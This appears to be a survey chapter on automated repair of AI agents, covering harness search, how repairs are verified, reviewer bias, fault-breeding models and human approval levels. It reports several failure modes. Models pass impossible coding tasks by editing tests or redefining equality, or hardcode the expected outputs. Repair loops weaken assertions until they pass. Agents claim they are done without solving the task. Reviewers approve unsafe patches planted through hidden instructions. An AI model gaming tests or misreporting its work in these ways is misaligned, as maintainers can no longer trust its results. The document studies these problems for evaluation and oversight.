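The best harness from this experiment averaged 48.6% on the test tasks, compared with 40.9% for the best harness designed by people. Accuracy rose from 29% to 45% on predicting criminal charges and from 77.8% to 86.8% on identifying diseases, but fell from 16% to 14% on a chemistry task. This harness is clearly better by the measure that the search optimises, but someone who used the agent only for chemistry would get less accurate results.

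Search differs from repairing a known fault mainly in what counts as success. A repair succeeds if one particular failure stops and everything else stays the same. A search accepts any change that raises the average, even if some results get worse, and it may leave a known fault in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the missing report accounts for 2 failures in 100 tasks, so repairing it can add at most 2 points. A search would instead select an edit that gains 5 points elsewhere, even if reports went missing slightly more often. But a search can also find improvements that no bug report would have suggested, such as a better way to choose examples for the prompt.

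A search may also find no improvement, and then it makes sense to change nothing. *HERO* (2026) reports a rerun of Meta-Harness, with GPT-5 writing the candidates, that kept the original harness whenever no candidate scored higher.

HarnessX, the system that piled up reminders, combines the two approaches. One agent condenses the traces, a second plans what to change, a third writes the edits and a fourth reviews them. Each edit must then pass fixed rules, one of which rejects any edit that makes a previously solved task fail. Across 15 pairings of a model with a benchmark, success rates rose by an average of 14.5 points.

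That average is biased upward because it takes the best round of each search and scores it on the same tasks that guided the edits. On 55 software issues, GPT-5.4's score rose from 45.5% to 63.6% by the third round but fell to 50.9% by the fifth. On GAIA's research questions, it never rose above its starting score of 73.8% and ended at 49.5%.

The rule against regressions failed to prevent this because it counts a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. An edit that lowers an agent's chance of solving a task in one attempt from 90% to 60% lowers its chance of passing that check only from 99% to 84%. Such an edit will usually pass the check, and several such edits can do serious damage before any task visibly fails.

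HarnessX did much better on GAIA when it could keep several versions of the harness and send each task to the version with the best record on similar tasks. An edit that helped some tasks and hurt others then became a new version instead of replacing the old one. The final score was 87.4%, but that was on tasks HarnessX had already seen in earlier rounds, so it isn't clear how well it would choose a version for a new task. A maintainer also has to look after several harnesses instead of one.

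## Deciding whether a repair worked

HarnessX accepted edits that gradually made an agent worse because its check was too weak to detect the damage. Any verdict on a repair is only as reliable as the test, program, model or person used to check it.

A passing test shows only that a fix is plausible, and more than half of mini-SWE-agent's plausible fixes for bugs in agents were wrong.

### From a passing test to a working repair

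A maintainer who accepts a repair because its test passes relies on four premises:

1. The test captures the intended behaviour.
2. The repair agent did not alter the test.
3. What worked before still works.
4. The result is not due to chance.

Tests often miss part of the intended behaviour, even on benchmarks that people have screened. SWE-ABS is a stricter set of tests for the 500 software issues in SWE-benchVerified. Of 14,446 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,682 (18.6%) failed the stricter ones, according to *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026). The problem seems to get worse on larger tasks. *SpecBench* (2026) tests agents on 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel, and finds that the gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests grows with the complexity of the task.

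An agent can also get a pass by tampering with the test. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) counts changing assertions, expected outputs or stored reference files as tampering, along with marking a test to be skipped. *Truthgate* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that no legitimate solution can pass. Frontier models often pass them anyway, for example by editing the tests or redefining when two values count as equal. Denying the repair agent write access to the tests prevents the edits, but the agent can still write code that recognises the tests' inputs and returns the expected answers. Hidden tests with different inputs make that harder.

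A test for the missing report can't show whether the repair broke another task, and passing it once may be luck if the agent only occasionally forgets the file.

The maintainer also has to be sure that the test ran on the repaired version. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, treats this as a separate question from whether the test distinguishes good work from bad. AgentBug-Smith's trouble with AgentScope was of this kind. Running the same test on the old version, where it should fail, helps catch such mistakes. An agent's claim to have finished is no substitute for a test. In one experiment Jarmak reports, a model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them.

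### How repeated repair weakens a test

If no test exists for a behaviour, a repair agent may write one, and if that test fails, the agent may repair the test. Li, Yu and Yuan (2026), in *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*, show how this can go wrong. In one Java project, a test adds a connection to a pool and should then check that the pool contains one connection. ChatAssert, a system that writes such checks and revises them when they fail, tried three versions:

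1. The pool called "default" contains exactly one connection. This failed because the connection was in a pool with another name.
2. The "default" pool contains more than zero connections. This failed for the same reason.
3. The object that manages the pools exists. This passed.

The last version would pass even if adding a connection did nothing.

Li and colleagues compared three methods of writing a test's final check, using 500 tests from 38 Java projects with that check removed. They measured the strength of the new checks by planting small faults in the code and counting how many each test detected, relative to the number detected with the developers' own check. The table shows the results with GPT-5 mini.

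| Method | Tests that passed | Planted faults detected | Cost of 500 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 61.4% | 91.7% | $0.07 |
| ChatAssert, with repeated repair | 73.2% | 86.3% | $3.13 |
| DCAware, with grounding | 88.2% | 92.8% | $0.87 |

The fault-detection column covers only the 183 cases where every method produced a passing test. Even a check that is always true detects 41.9% of the faults in those cases, because some faults crash the program before it reaches the check. ChatAssert's tests passed more often than those from a single attempt but detected fewer faults when they did. Repeated repair still helped overall. If a failed test counts as detecting nothing, ChatAssert detected 61.6% of the faults across all usable cases, compared with 54.6% for a single attempt. But a maintainer who saw only the pass rate would overestimate the improvement.

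Li and colleagues propose DCAware, which bases the expected result on values from the running program before the model writes the check. It gives the model a shortened version of the relevant code and asks which values the model needs to know. A debugger pauses the program where the check belongs and reads those values, and the model then writes the check once. In the connection example, the resulting check used the pool's real name and required exactly one connection.

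DCAware assumes that the current program behaves correctly, so it is suitable for protecting what an agent already does well, but not for defining what a repair should achieve. If it observed the agent that forgets the report, it could record that no file is produced as the expected result. The expected result for the behaviour under repair has to come from the user's request, a specification or a person.

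### Comparing repair with a fresh attempt

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, studied two small Qwen models that wrote tests for programming problems. Each test consists of an input and an expected output. On 114 problems reserved for evaluation, when three accepted solutions gave the same output for an input, the models' expected outputs matched it only 27.8% and 50.1% of the time. A common shortcut is to run one accepted solution on the input and treat its output as the right answer, but that output can also be wrong.

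The researchers used this shortcut to test whether evolving a set of tests improves it. They took up to three tests from the model, made six variants by mechanically changing the inputs, and kept the tests that exposed the most faulty programs. They then measured how many other faulty programs the selected tests caught. With a single accepted solution as the oracle, the variants seemed to raise the share caught by 11.6 and 12.6 percentage points for the two models. When they ran the tests on the other accepted solutions and removed any on which the solutions disagreed, the gains fell to 2.1 and 2.2 points.

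Most of the apparent improvement came from inputs that the problem statement didn't allow. Two reviewers examined 300 of the removed tests and agreed that 94.4% (a weighted estimate) had invalid inputs. Across the four combinations of model and problem set, relying on one solution inflated the gain by 9.46 to 14.85 points. Adding a second accepted solution removed most of that inflation.

Liang and colleagues also compared the variants with fresh attempts, in which the model wrote more tests from the original prompt. With the same number of candidate tests, the fresh attempts caught 6.01 to 18.83 points more of the faulty programs, but they used three model calls while the variants used only one.

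A further experiment came closer to a repair loop. Over three rounds, each model received feedback on which faulty programs its earlier tests had caught. Placebo feedback had the same form but shuffled which test had caught which program. Real feedback beat the placebo by 0.13 points with one model and trailed it by 0.50 with the other, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. A follow-up on 138 other problems was also inconclusive. The feedback may be more useful to a stronger model, or on software with more informative error messages.

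A sensible way to evaluate a repair agent is to compare it with fresh attempts from the original version that cost the same in total. If five rounds of repair do no better than five independent attempts, what the agent learned between rounds probably added little.

### What model reviewers catch

A model can also act as the oracle, or review a repair after it has passed the tests. Shen and colleagues, two of whom work for a company whose tool uses such reviews, asked three Claude models to review 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests, but the stricter tests and a manual recheck of the labels classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The models could read the code and run their own tests, but they couldn't see the official fix or the tests behind the labels.

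| Reviewer, November 2026 | Wrong patches accepted: low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct patches rejected at high effort | Cost at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2 of 35 | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 3 of 35 | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 4 of 35 | $0.008 |

When the models rejected a wrong patch, they usually named the defect that the stricter test checks for. But even at high effort, they accepted about half of the wrong patches. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, roughly the rate among passing Django patches, then 83.3% of accepted patches would be correct without review, and 90.9% would be correct after review by Opus 5.5 at medium effort. The review is worthwhile at about nine cents per patch, but it is too weak to replace good tests.

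These numbers may somewhat understate how well the reviewers did. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Opus also often remembered the official Django fix. Reviews that drew on this memory accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% for the others. The patches in those reviews might have been harder to judge, but remembering the fix clearly didn't guarantee a better review.

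### Whether judges favour their own work

Language models that judge answers tend to prefer their own to those of other models, according to the studies that *Beyond the Surface* (2025) builds on. If this carries over to software repair, a repair agent that reviews its own changes will be too lenient.

A preference for one's own work isn't necessarily a bias, because that work may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* therefore compares a judge's scores with an independent measure of quality. For code, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) uses test results. Let J be 1 if the judge accepts a piece of code and 0 otherwise, and let O be 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 otherwise. Over n pieces of code, the judge's bias is

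b = (1/n) Σ (Jᵢ − Oᵢ)

A positive b means that the judge wrongly accepts more patches than it wrongly rejects. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 wrong patches and rejected 2 correct ones, so b = (26 − 2)/90 ≈ 0.27. This shows general leniency, but showing that a judge favours its own work requires a higher b for its own code than for other code.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested models on their own fixes. A model wrote a patch for a SWE-bench issue and rated its correctness from 0 to 10, either in the same conversation or in a new one where the patch appeared in a user's message. About 99% of the time, ratings from a new conversation were higher for a patch that passed the tests than for one that failed. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in a later turn of the original conversation, and to 89% when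 it rated the patch in the same response that contained it. Rating in the original conversation raised scores mainly for incorrect patches, which a reviewer most needs to catch.

The effect can be large where security is at stake. In one setting, models reviewed an unsafe patch that had been written in response to malicious instructions hidden in the code. They were five times as likely to approve it when they reviewed it as their own earlier work. Merely telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference, and neither did allowing more reasoning. None of the ten models tested was newer than GPT-5, so the size of the effect may be different in newer models.

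Other experiments found little or no bias. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) used a program to verify that an edit fixed a draft without breaking any other requirement. Models from four families treated such edits the same way whether the draft was their own or another model's. The experiment used text drafts and mid-tier models.

In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's code in 63–64% of the same comparisons. Much of the remaining difference came from a preference for documented code. After the researchers put all the code into a uniform style, no significant self-preference remained.

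These results suggest that the setting of a review matters more than whether the author and the reviewer are the same model. A maintainer can avoid much of the problem by starting a new session for the review and removing comments that only make a patch look careful, but a new session won't remove blind spots that come from the model. Testing a reviewer on patches with known defects is also worthwhile, because reviewers differ in overall strictness. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three agents graded one another's research papers, and every author received its lowest scores from Codex and its highest from Kimi Code.

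### Keeping track of regressions

A repair agent that makes many changes needs to remember which faults it has already fixed. *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a record of each recurring problem in the agent it maintains. The record contains the problem's status, the evidence for the problem, the changes the system has tried, and what happened after each one.

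| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Active | The latest evaluation shows the problem |
| Tentatively fixed | The problem no longer appears |
| Confirmed fixed | The problem has stayed absent for two evaluations in a row |
| Regressed | A problem marked as fixed has returned |

ADIAS uses the record to decide what to repair next and which earlier version of the agent to start from. This seems to help. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it averaged 88.8% on three benchmarks, but only 52.7% when it had to work from an unsorted archive of old versions, traces and diagnoses. Jiang and colleagues selected the best version on one set of tasks and measured it on another, which avoids the bias in HarnessX's reported gains.

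The experiment doesn't establish how often "confirmed fixed" is right. Each round uses 15 training episodes, so two rounds provide 30. An unrepaired fault that affects one episode in twenty has a 21% chance of appearing in none of them (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). A diagnosing model may also overlook a fault that does appear. For rare but serious faults, a maintainer would need more runs, or tests that recreate the conditions that cause them.

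Many teams add each repaired failure to a test suite and rerun the suite after every change. This protects against those failures returning, but it doesn't test tasks that have always worked. Suppose the invoice agent's suite contains tests for the missing report and the table from the wrong year. A new harness rule prevents a run from ending until a file exists, and both tests pass. But the rule also blocks a request for just the date of an invoice, because that task doesn't produce a file. The suite doesn't test such requests because the agent had never failed one. Adding a sample of ordinary successful tasks, and changing it occasionally, would give the maintainer a better chance of noticing the problem.

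### Repairing the oracle

Tests can also become wrong after release. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents. People and models had reviewed it before release, yet 28 tasks needed repair. In 43% of those, an outside package, website or service had changed. In 57%, the instructions and the test disagreed. For example, one test required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, which the instructions didn't mention. In 29%, the task had too little time, memory or other resources. Some tasks had more than one problem.

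The researchers ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. Agents' scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and their rankings by up to three places, although the overall order stayed similar. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. On each of these five, at most 15% of attempts passed before the repair and more than half passed afterwards, largely because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. Other repairs made tests stricter and lowered scores. After the tests change, a maintainer also has to rerun the old version of an agent. Otherwise, a better score may reflect the change in the tests rather than in the agent.

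Time limits also affected the conclusions. With GPT-5.4, the Codex harness scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2, a simpler harness, at the standard limit. Most of that gap disappeared when both had much more time, so Codex's advantage was mainly speed. Similarly, a repair that slows an agent down could appear to have made it less capable.

Buchanan and colleagues used agents to find the defects and propose repairs. One agent gathered traces and user complaints, another diagnosed each task, and a third challenged the diagnosis and ran a known correct solution. The agents flagged 71.4% of the tasks in the final set of repairs, but only 57.1% of the tasks they flagged belonged to that set. People therefore reviewed every proposed change before release.

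That review mattered because some of the proposals only relaxed the check until the reported solution passed, much as ChatAssert did. Correcting an unfair test and weakening a fair one can both make a previously failing solution pass. Running a known correct solution can't distinguish them, since it should pass either way. A maintainer also needs some known wrong solutions, which the revised test should still reject.

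## When automated repair raises reliability and when it lowers it

A repair agent can make another agent more reliable by getting it working again sooner, or by removing faults so that it fails less often. It can easily be fast because it starts as soon as an alarm goes off. Its effect on the number of faults depends on how often its repairs work and how often they break something else.

### Faster recovery can hide more failures

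*Availability* is the share of time that a system is working:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the invoice agent runs for an average of 100 hours between failures and a person takes an average of 10 hours to get it running again. Its availability is 100/110, or 90.9%. A repair agent then cuts the average repair time to 6 minutes, but its changes add so many faults that the invoice agent runs for an average of only 20 hours between failures. Availability rises to 20/20.1, or 99.5%, but the number of failures per 1,000 hours also rises, from about 9 to about 50.

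This formula depends only on the ratio of the two times, so repair that is 100 times faster can offset failures that are 100 times as frequent. That may be a good trade if a failure just makes users wait, since total downtime in the example falls from 91 hours to 5. But if each failure can send a wrong payment, the trade is bad because restarting the agent doesn't recover the money. Availability also doesn't reflect silent failures, so an agent that reports wrong totals for a month counts as available the whole time.

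The repair agent can also be unavailable. If it depends on the same model provider as the agent it maintains, one outage stops both. Jarmak recommends keeping the recovery path outside the failure domain, the set of components that a single failure can take down.

### How repairs can breed faults

A simple model shows when repair reduces the number of faults. It is an illustration and not a description of any real system. Each attempt to repair a fault removes it with probability c and adds b new faults on average, whether or not it succeeds. The repair agent keeps trying until the fault is gone, which takes 1/c attempts on average, so each fault breeds

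R = b/c

new faults before it disappears. Each of those breeds R more, and so on. If R is below 1, one original fault leads to this many faults in all, including itself:

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

If R is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. The table uses b = 0.1, which means one new fault for every ten attempts.

| Chance of removing the fault (c) | Average attempts per fault | New faults per fault (R) | Total faults per original |
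|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.09 | 11.1 | 1.11 | Grows without limit |

Each attempt carries the same risk in all three rows, but the less capable repair agent does more damage because it needs more attempts. A value of 0.09 is plausible, since mini-SWE-agent correctly fixed 9% of the bugs in Live-Harness-Bench when it ran on a small 2025 model.

Undoing failed repair attempts greatly reduces the number of faults. If only the successful attempt stays in the code, each fault leads to b new ones instead of b/c, and the total for even the repair agent in the last row is only 1/(1 − 0.1), or 1.11, faults per original. This only works if the maintainer has a test that detects failed attempts.

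Detection matters as well, because nobody repairs a fault that nobody notices. Let d be the share of faults that somebody or something notices. Only those lead to repairs, so each fault now breeds dR new ones on average. As long as dR is below 1, the number of silent faults left per original is

(1 − d)/(1 − dR)

With d = 0.8 and repairs that add no faults, 0.2 silent faults remain per original fault, and 0.33 remain when R = 0.5. For the repair agent with c = 0.09, dR is 0.89, so the process ends, but it leaves 1.8 silent faults per original. The maintainer would see no remaining faults, even though the agent has more than it started with. This can happen whenever R is above 1. A repair loop that weakens its own tests makes matters worse by lowering d.

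Real systems break several of the model's assumptions:

- **Every fault is equally hard to repair.** Suppose half of all faults have c = 0.9 and half have c = 0.1. The average is still 0.5, but the hard faults take ten attempts each, which raises the average R from 0.2 to 0.56 and the total from 1.25 to 2.25.
- **The repair agent never gives up.** In practice it has a budget. Stopping limits the breeding but leaves the fault in place.
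- **New failures come from new faults.** A repair can also expose an old fault that the agent never reached before, as may have happened in CUADebug's runs that met another error after the first was corrected.
- **Nothing else adds faults.** Updates to libraries and models add them without any repair.
- **New faults are as easy to notice as old ones.** They may be harder to notice if the repair agent's tests share its misunderstandings.

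Engineers studied this problem, which they call imperfect debugging, long before AI agents existed. *On a software reliability growth model with error generation* (1995) separates primary errors, which developers make while writing software, from secondary errors, which they make while debugging it. The software researcher Capers Jones estimated that about 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, and over 20% in some very complex, poorly structured applications, according to the blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011). If R equals these percentages, one original fault leads to about 1.08 faults in ordinary software and 1.25 in the complex applications.

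Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, examined fixes in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system, and judged at least 14.8–24.4% of the sampled fixes for post-release bugs to be incorrect. That figure includes fixes that simply failed, so it doesn't separate a low c from a high b. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, describe breeding over several generations, in which the fix for one regression causes the next.

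### What agents' changes do to working software

Most measurements of agents come from ordinary software. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested four coding agents on bugs that require edits in several places. Of Qwen Code's 396 repairs, 125 were improvements, 230 made no difference and 41 caused regressions. If each improvement removed one fault and each regression added one, R would be 41/125, or about 0.33. Even in 2025, R depended heavily on the agent. On average, Claude Code and Codex reduced the number of failing tests, whereas Qwen Code and Gemini CLI increased it.

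A change that does exactly what someone asked for can also introduce a fault. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 cases in which a developer's change introduced a defect that another change repaired, typically about three months later. They gave the original tasks to eleven models and used hidden tests to check for the defects. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they completed only 14.8% of all tasks without the defect.

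In one of these tasks, the agent had to reorder two operations in a Python library. After the change, the library read certain inputs twice, but those inputs could be read only once, so the second read returned nothing. One line of code to store the values first would have prevented this, but all eleven models left it out.

Every task in this benchmark contains a pitfall that had already led a developer to make a mistake, so the 14.8% figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary changes add faults. In a second, more useful test, the researchers described the defect to five of the models, which then repaired it 91.2% of the time, compared with 19.9% when they had to foresee it themselves. In the model above, this means c was high and d was low.

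Patel and colleagues also had agents review and correct their own finished work, using the review commands built into Claude Code and Codex. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks, out of 212.

| Model | Completed: before review | After review | Completed without the defect: before review | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 179 | 148 | 39 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 165 | 145 | 52 | 76 |
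| Claude Sonnet 5 | 127 | 121 | 36 | 39 |

Reviews removed some hidden defects but also broke working code. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 12 more tasks ended without the defect, but 31 fewer met the original requirements. A maintainer who reran the original tests after the review could have rejected many of the harmful corrections.

An agent that maintains the same software for a long time also has to build on its own earlier mistakes. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. They ran each later task twice, once from code containing the developers' earlier changes and once from code containing the agent's own. Five coding systems, each run with both GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started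 from their own code. The share of runs that completed the new task and also passed all earlier tests fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

Nearly all of this gap came from inherited failures. In 68% of cases, the agent's own code already failed tests from earlier tasks, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. In one project, an agent wrote faulty code for splitting a file into lines and then reused it for the next feature. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests, agents did about as well as when they started from the developers' code.

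In 28% of these inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the failure came from missing work rather than a fault that a repair added. The agents also couldn't see the hidden tests, and nobody asked them to repair earlier work. The result therefore shows that agents seldom notice and fix inherited faults without being told, not that they can't fix them. Checking each change before building on it seems to prevent most of the harm.

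Longer sequences suggest that b and c change over time. *SWE-CI* (2026) found that regressions became more frequent as maintenance went on, although for 11 of 20 models each regression tended to affect a smaller share of the tests. The paper suggests this happens because agents finish the easy work early and then resort to trial and error on the rest.

Security can get worse even while a program's functions improve. A model revising code sometimes removes a check on user input while pursuing another goal, and the loss is easy to miss because ordinary tests may well keep passing. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) found substantially more vulnerabilities in later rounds of revision and recommends at most three rounds between human reviews. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports that security got worse in 28.6% of cases even when the prompt asked for stronger security. Its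 experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may do better.

There is less evidence about repairs to agents themselves, and it is mixed. With revised prompts, IBM's CUGA gained more tasks than it lost, whereas HarnessX's automatic edits left GPT-5.4 far below its starting score on GAIA. These results are measured in tasks, not faults, but they suggest repairs to an agent can fall on either side of the threshold.

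### Why two agents can miss the same fault

So far d has been a fixed number. In practice it depends on who or what is looking for the fault, and a repair agent may be especially likely to miss the faults that its own underlying model tends to produce.

Software engineers faced a similar question when they tried to make programs safer by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 separately written versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, versions failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. Butler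 and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry test. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

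Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry error. The specification requires programs to test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle can be far larger, so the program wrongly rejects points that fit. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several tools.

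Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounts for about 218 of the 387. When two programs in a group shared the geometry mistake, the third couldn't outvote them, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

A maintained agent and its repair agent can make the same mistake. Suppose a user asks for "the 2025 invoices", meaning those issued in 2025, and the invoice agent adds up those paid in 2025. A repair agent built on the same model may misread the request the same way. If so, it will find nothing wrong at that step and look for the fault elsewhere. If it writes a test, the test may require the wrong total.

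Generated tests can inherit errors from the code they check. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou (2026) found that tests a model wrote after generating faulty code caught significantly fewer faults than tests written independently of the code. A repair agent can reduce this risk by writing the test from the user's request before it reads the code or reasoning of the agent it is repairing.

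Starting a new session doesn't always stop a model from accepting its own errors more readily than others'. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, each time in a fresh context. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each set of errors was, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. At those odds, a model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own. The models didn't know which model had written each answer, so a preference for answers they knew were their own can't explain the result. Medical images are very different from agent traces, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

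### What a different model adds

The fault-breeding model gives a rough estimate of how much a second reviewer's independence matters. Suppose one reviewer notices 80% of faults (d = 0.8) and R is 0.5, which leaves 0.33 silent faults per original fault. Adding a fully independent reviewer with the same ability would raise d to 0.96 and leave only 0.08. A second reviewer that missed exactly the same faults would leave the figure at 0.33. One that caught a quarter of the faults the first missed would raise d to 0.85 and leave 0.26.

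Different models do seem to be worth more than repeated use of one model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on puzzles, mathematics and factual questions. They measured how much filtering answers through a checker improves them:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

The gain from checking was usually largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. It shrank as the checker's answers and the original model's became more alike. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

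In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, many of them small or old, write programs for 224 contest problems. They then combined the programs in groups of five that voted on each answer. Groups drawn from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. Varying the prompt made almost no difference, so giving a repair agent a new role or new instructions probably does little to make its errors independent.

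Even models from different companies share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, though some correlation is expected because a surprising event will make any sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. If the trend with accuracy has continued, switching providers may add less independence now than it did in 2025.

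The other model also has to be capable enough to find the errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested models on difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't identify the errors of stronger models, while GPT-5 was better at criticising its own answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro was. In Song's review experiment, two sessions with the same model both found 52% of the planted errors that either one found, compared with 37–46% for sessions with different models. But a lightweight model from another developer scored no higher than a fresh session with the original model. Song lacks the raw output for the same-model reviews, which makes the comparison less certain.

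Sometimes using a different model adds nothing. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three small services. A fresh session working from the specification found more of them than the builder agent's own tests did, but using a model from another provider didn't increase the number. The builder had understood the specification and written correct programs, but its tests had gaps. A fresh session can fill such gaps, while a different model should matter more when the original model has misunderstood something.

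If the request is ambiguous, two different models may both misread it. Ron and colleagues traced some of the shared failures in their experiment to an unclear passage about angles in the specification. The fresh sessions in Sion and April's study also exposed ambiguities in the specification. The person who wrote the request can resolve these better than a third model.

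## How much of the repair work runs without a person

The person who wrote a request can clear up a misunderstanding only if the repair process gives them a chance to. Companies offer that chance at different points in the process, so it helps to sort repair systems by which tasks a person still does.

| What a person still does | What happens when the invoice agent doesn't save its report |
|---|---|
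| Reads the diagnosis | The repair agent explains that the run never wrote the file, and an engineer makes the repair |
| Approves the fix | The repair agent drafts a check for the file, which goes live once an engineer accepts it |
| Reviews after deployment | The check goes live immediately, and an engineer looks at it later and can undo it |
| Steps in when the system gives up | An engineer hears about the failure only if the repair agent can't fix it |

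The IBM team that revised CUGA's prompts worked in the first of these ways. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) classifies agents in general by the user's role. At level four of five, the user is an approver, and at level five, an observer who can only read logs and switch the agent off. Several commercial repair agents now operate at level four, where the paper leaves open how to prevent "meaningless approvals".

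### LangSmith Engine

In May 2026, Tannyhill (2026), in *Introducing LangSmith Engine*, announced a repair agent that works from the traces in LangSmith, a monitoring tool from the company LangChain. LangChain's *How we built LangSmith Engine* explains its steps:

1. **Screen the traces.** A busy agent can produce tens of thousands of traces, so Engine reduces each one to a skeleton. For every turn, this lists who acted, which tool they used, how long it took and how much text it produced. A small model, Claude Haiku, goes through the traces in groups of about 20 and flags suspicious ones. Traces with complaints or bad scores get priority.
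2. **Investigate and group.** Other agents read the flagged traces in full, along with the maintained agent's code if the customer has connected it. Engine groups failures that share a pattern into one issue, with a severity and the supporting traces.
3. **Propose checks.** Engine writes an evaluator, a program or model prompt that should detect the same failure in new traces, and tries it on the failing ones. It also turns those traces into test cases.
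4. **Draft a fix.** A separate agent writes the change to the code or prompt. LangChain split the work after finding that one agent struggled to find issues and fix them reliably in the same pass.
5. **Keep watching.** If the failure returns after someone has closed the issue, Engine reopens it.

In Tannyhill's illustration, a support agent tries to cancel subscriptions when customers only ask about their options. Engine traces this to an ambiguous tool description and drafts a clearer one.

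The screening step is likely to miss some failures. A trace's skeleton shows when an agent calls the same tool ten times, but it looks the same whether the agent opened the 2024 invoices or the 2025 ones. The screener can search the full trace, but something has to prompt the search. Testing an evaluator only on failing traces also doesn't reveal false alarms, because an evaluator that flagged every run would pass. Someone should test it on successful runs too.

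LangSmith Engine screens traces and opens and reopens issues without human approval. It can also propose pull requests (code changes submitted for review), but a person must merge every one. A person also decides which test cases to keep. The role of evaluators has changed since the launch. As of July 2026, LangChain's product documentation, *LangSmith Engine*, included deploying an evaluator in the cycle. By December, LangChain instead described Engine as attaching new traces that match the failure to the existing issue.

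When users close an issue or mark it as wrongly flagged, Engine also gives that kind of issue lower priority in later scans. This reduces noise, but it could also lower the priority of harmful issues if a team closes them because it is too busy. Users can correct the resulting rules by hand.

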